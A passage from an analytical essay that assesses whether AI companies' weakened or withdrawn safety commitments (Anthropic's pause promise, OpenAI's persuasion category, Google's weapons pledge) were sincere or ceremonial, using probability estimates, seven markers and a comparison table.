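The bottom two rows follow from the same assumptions. A weakening that is explained, or that comes well before the rule applies, leaves the observer slightly less suspicious than before. So the details of a weakening matter far more than the fact that it happened. (The 62% and the 89% describe the same event in less and more detail, so it would be a mistake to multiply the evidence together.)

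The starting odds matter too. An observer who began with only a 20% suspicion of ceremony would reach 67% after the unexplained late weakening.

The 5% figure is probably too low for sincere companies, because a company with an unheld promise is under the most pressure just before the rule applies. Suppose half of all commitments are ceremonial, a quarter are sincere but unheld promises, and a quarter come from companies that change rules only when they learn something. Suppose also that the chance of an unexplained late weakening is 40% for the first group, 30% for the second and 1% for the third. A commitment weakened this way then has a 72% probability of being ceremonial, 27% of being an unheld promise and 1% of being legitimately updated. The late timing nearly rules out honest learning, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the company ever meant what it wrote.

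### Seven markers

Weakening a rule just before it would apply is suspicious, because new evidence can arrive at any time, but a rule is most burdensome when it is about to apply. The relevant moment is when the company would first have had to do something burdensome, which may come long before a formal deadline.

A company that changes a commitment because of new evidence should be able to say what it learned and when. If it could have made the same argument on the day it wrote the rule, that argument doesn't explain why it changed the rule now. This test is less useful for commitments based on values, such as a refusal to build weapons, because people can honestly change their values without new evidence.

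**A redline**, or marked-up copy, makes it hard to bury a change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies and checked whether each company's own account would have told a reader what changed. Companies published an account for eight of the revisions. Of the 392 material changes in those eight, 64% could not be learned from the account. For about half of those, the account named only the general subject, and for the rest it gave no indication at all. Google DeepMind, for example, said it had "sharpened" its capability levels in a revision that removed a number from its threshold for AI research.

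Zhu found that companies failed to identify 70% of the weakenings in their safety commitments but only 52% of the strengthenings. If companies were just losing track of details, they should miss both at about the same rate, so Zhu thinks the pattern fits decoupling. Zhu doesn't infer intent, since the people who write changelogs may be the ones who championed the new measures. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did much of the coding and no one independent of the author checked it. Companies also failed to identify about half of their strengthenings, so a single missing changelog entry is weak evidence that a company is hiding a weakening.

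A company that still cares about the purpose of a rule should want to replace what it removes. But a new report or committee can also be ceremonial, as the grievance procedures Edelman studied often were. The replacement is more convincing if it produces results the company would rather not have. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report did so by disclosing several of the company's own lapses.

Approval of a change is stronger evidence of an honest update if it comes from someone who doesn't gain from weakening the commitment and could have refused. A company's board is somewhat better than its chief executive, and an outside body with a veto would be much better than either, but none of the voluntary frameworks has one.

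**Burdens under the old text.** A commitment is ceremonial if it doesn't change decisions when keeping it is burdensome, so this marker tests for ceremony most directly. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says the ASL-3 standard required Anthropic's teams to build classifiers into its products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, rule on requests for exemptions and get partner companies to run the same protections. Staff who wanted to loosen something often heard that they would have to explain it in the next public update. Karnofsky worked on the policy and is not a neutral witness, but he describes the kind of daily conflict between rules and work that decoupled organisations avoid.

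A company that learns from experience should find that some of its rules were too weak and others too strict. In Zhu's data, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them to another document. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. Counting those as tightening lowers that share to about 48%, close to the even split in the rougher count of revisions by type. Even a run of weakenings can be honest if a company deliberately started with strict rules because it knew so little.

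When the markers disagree, past costs and timing should usually count for more than explanations and redlines. A company can write a plausible explanation in an afternoon and produce a redline in minutes, but it can't easily fake having spent money and lost customers over a rule, or choose when a model will reach a threshold.

### Four weakened commitments

| Marker | OpenAI removes persuasion | Anthropic excludes more insiders | Anthropic withdraws its pause promise | Google deletes its weapons and surveillance pledge |
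|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | No model had publicly reached High | Eight days before the standard applied | No halt was due, but one threshold was close | Over a year before its classified Gemini deal |
| New evidence | None cited | None cited | Some | None cited |
| Redline | No | Yes | No | No |
| Compensating measure | Usage rules and investigations | None | Risk Reports and a Roadmap | Promises of oversight and due diligence |
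| Approval | OpenAI's leadership | Board, after consulting the Trust | Board, after consulting the Trust | Google named no approver |
| Earlier costs | Little public evidence | Yes, for ASL-3 as a whole | Yes, for ASL-3 | Yes, the Project Maven renewal |
| Tightening elsewhere | Yes, in the same revision | Yes, six weeks earlier | Yes, in later versions | Yes, on the same day, for other dangers |

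OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework is the hardest case to judge. OpenAI explained the removal as a matter of scope, and in the same revision it made its top cybersecurity threshold easier to reach, which a company that only wanted fewer constraints would have had little reason to do. But it cited no new evidence and didn't even keep persuasion as a research category. Outsiders also know too little about whether the category had ever changed a decision. The removal could be an honest narrowing of the framework, or OpenAI could have dropped a category that had never mattered much to it. The illustrative calculation would change an observer's initial estimate very little.

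**Insiders.** Anthropic published the exact edit, which counts in its favor, though it described the edit as a "minor revision" to a footnote. It also gave a technical reason, unlike in the 89% example, where a late weakening went unexplained. But the reason wasn't new, and the change came just before the company had to comply. The most natural reading is that this was an unheld promise. Anthropic put real work into the security standard, probably couldn't meet one part of it in time, and could remove that part. A company with a purely ceremonial standard would have had less need to edit it, because it could have claimed to comply and avoided an inspection.

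The evidence that people at Anthropic meant the promise to pause is fairly good. Mowshowitz notes that Evan Hubinger, one of the promise's strongest defenders on the staff, had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force Anthropic to pause, which suggests he didn't consider them ceremonial. The company also paid for ASL-3 safeguards, argued at length for withdrawing the promise, and offered something in return.

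Anthropic was candid about its main decision but less open about the details. Zhu counted 86 material changes in version 3.0 and found that Anthropic's account did not clearly identify 58 of them, including 27 that it didn't mention even in general terms. One of these was the removal of a duty to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Such omissions may be careless or evasive.

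Anthropic withdrew the promise for a mixture of reasons. It had learned that biological evaluations give ambiguous results, which make a threshold a poor alarm, and changing a commitment for that reason is legitimate updating. But it already knew in 2023 that it had rivals and that stopping would be expensive. To the extent that it withdrew the promise for those reasons, it had never really been committed to it, because the main change was that the expense had become more immediate.

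Google was the least open about its revision, since it replaced its list of banned AI uses without mentioning the old one. Yet the pledge wasn't obviously ceremonial when Google made it, because the company gave up the Project Maven renewal that same month. Pressure from employees had forced that decision and also held the pledge in place. By 2025 employees had less power, and the pledge had long since helped Google by calming their protest. A sincere change of mind about helping democracies defend themselves would explain only part of the deletion, since Google removed the ban for every customer.

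### Is an open withdrawal better than a broken promise?

Williams and Freund preferred open withdrawal to the likely alternative, a promise the company wouldn't keep. Even Mowshowitz, who is much more critical, thinks breaking a commitment early and officially shows more integrity than breaking it silently later. An early warning lets employees, regulators and other companies change their plans while doing so is still useful.

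Meyer and Rowan's theory supports this view. They expect organisations to prefer decoupling because an organisation damages its legitimacy if it openly admits that its rules don't fit its work, or if it says the present arrangement is unworkable and promises reform. Anthropic did both in February 2026. A company that wanted only the appearance of a pause commitment could have left the sentence in place and kept concluding that its models were below the threshold.

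Critics answer that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company's business, because any company will keep a promise that is easy to keep. A promise dropped once it becomes hard to keep never bound the company. They also see a pattern of abandoned commitments. Mowshowitz quotes Ruben Bloom, who recalls Anthropic employees saying in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI. After Anthropic abandoned that idea, the Responsible Scaling Policy became the reason to trust it, and then Anthropic dropped the policy's central promise too. If people trust each new promise as much as they trusted the last one, the company benefits every time without ever having to keep a promise that hurts its business.

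A commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes noticed that critics of the change tend to talk about duties and broken promises, while defenders talk about consequences. But Kydland and Prescott's argument is entirely about consequences, and it supports the critics. Dropping the promise may well be the best decision on the day, but a company known to decide that way will end up worse off because nobody will believe its next promise.

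The researcher known as davidad argued that voluntary commitments to slow down made sense in 2024 as small steps towards an agreement among many countries, but no longer did in 2026. That is a good reason to end a promise whose stated aim was to bring about such an agreement. But Anthropic presented its promise as a way to keep its models' risks acceptable, and the failure of international talks doesn't make the models safer.

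Anthropic's old policy led it to build safeguards that annoyed its customers and took up the time of many departments, so it goes too far to say the policy "never bound anyone." But the policy couldn't make the company accept a halt that might last years. A promise can hold until keeping it becomes too burdensome, and outsiders could infer from the withdrawal roughly where that point was for Anthropic. They should trust the company's next promise less as a result, but not treat it as worthless.

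Both sides are right because they are making different comparisons. Openly withdrawing a commitment is better than secretly breaking it, but much worse than making one that someone outside the company can enforce.

### Rules that no model ever triggered

Defenders of these companies can object that judging whether a commitment was ceremonial is speculative. No model ever triggered Anthropic's duty to pause, so nobody knows whether the company would have paused, and removing the rule is no evidence either way.

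The objection is right that years without a violation prove nothing, since a company can't break a rule that has never applied to it. But a promise to pause is supposed to affect behaviour long before a pause, because a company that expects to have to stop will hurry to finish its safeguards, and outsiders can look for that preparation. Karnofsky describes strong effort towards ASL-3 and weaker effort towards the level above it. This suggests that the policy was affecting decisions about ASL-3 but had little effect on decisions about the next level, before anyone could have tested the higher level directly.

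Companies also have frequent occasions to meet or miss the lesser duties in the same document, such as testing deadlines and reporting requirements. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their frameworks, and proposes that independent reviewers check. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to such reviews. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's current policy as providing for an annual review of its main procedural commitments. A company that quietly misses easy duties is unlikely to honour a difficult one, but keeping a testing schedule is little evidence that a company would be willing to halt a product.

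Sometimes a rule is tested and the company denies that it applied. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over OpenAI's safeguards against misaligned models. OpenAI argued that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were meant only for models that also showed long-range autonomy, which it said it had no robust way to evaluate. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, thought the wording was clear. Even if OpenAI's reading was sincere, it made the safeguards depend on an ability the company couldn't reliably detect, and no independent body could settle the dispute before a release. This case is much better evidence that a commitment is ceremonial than a rule that was never tested.

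Researchers can also examine a commitment's text before events test it. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the framework's provisions by whether they demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. The paper finds that the framework calls for evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks and allows the chief executive to deploy very dangerous models. A company can't violate a rule that leaves the final choice to its chief executive, so events may never show whether such a rule is ceremonial. This kind of analysis shows only what a company is permitted to do. OpenAI delayed parts of its work on Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra under a text that gave it a great deal of freedom, and those decisions are better evidence of its intentions than the wording.
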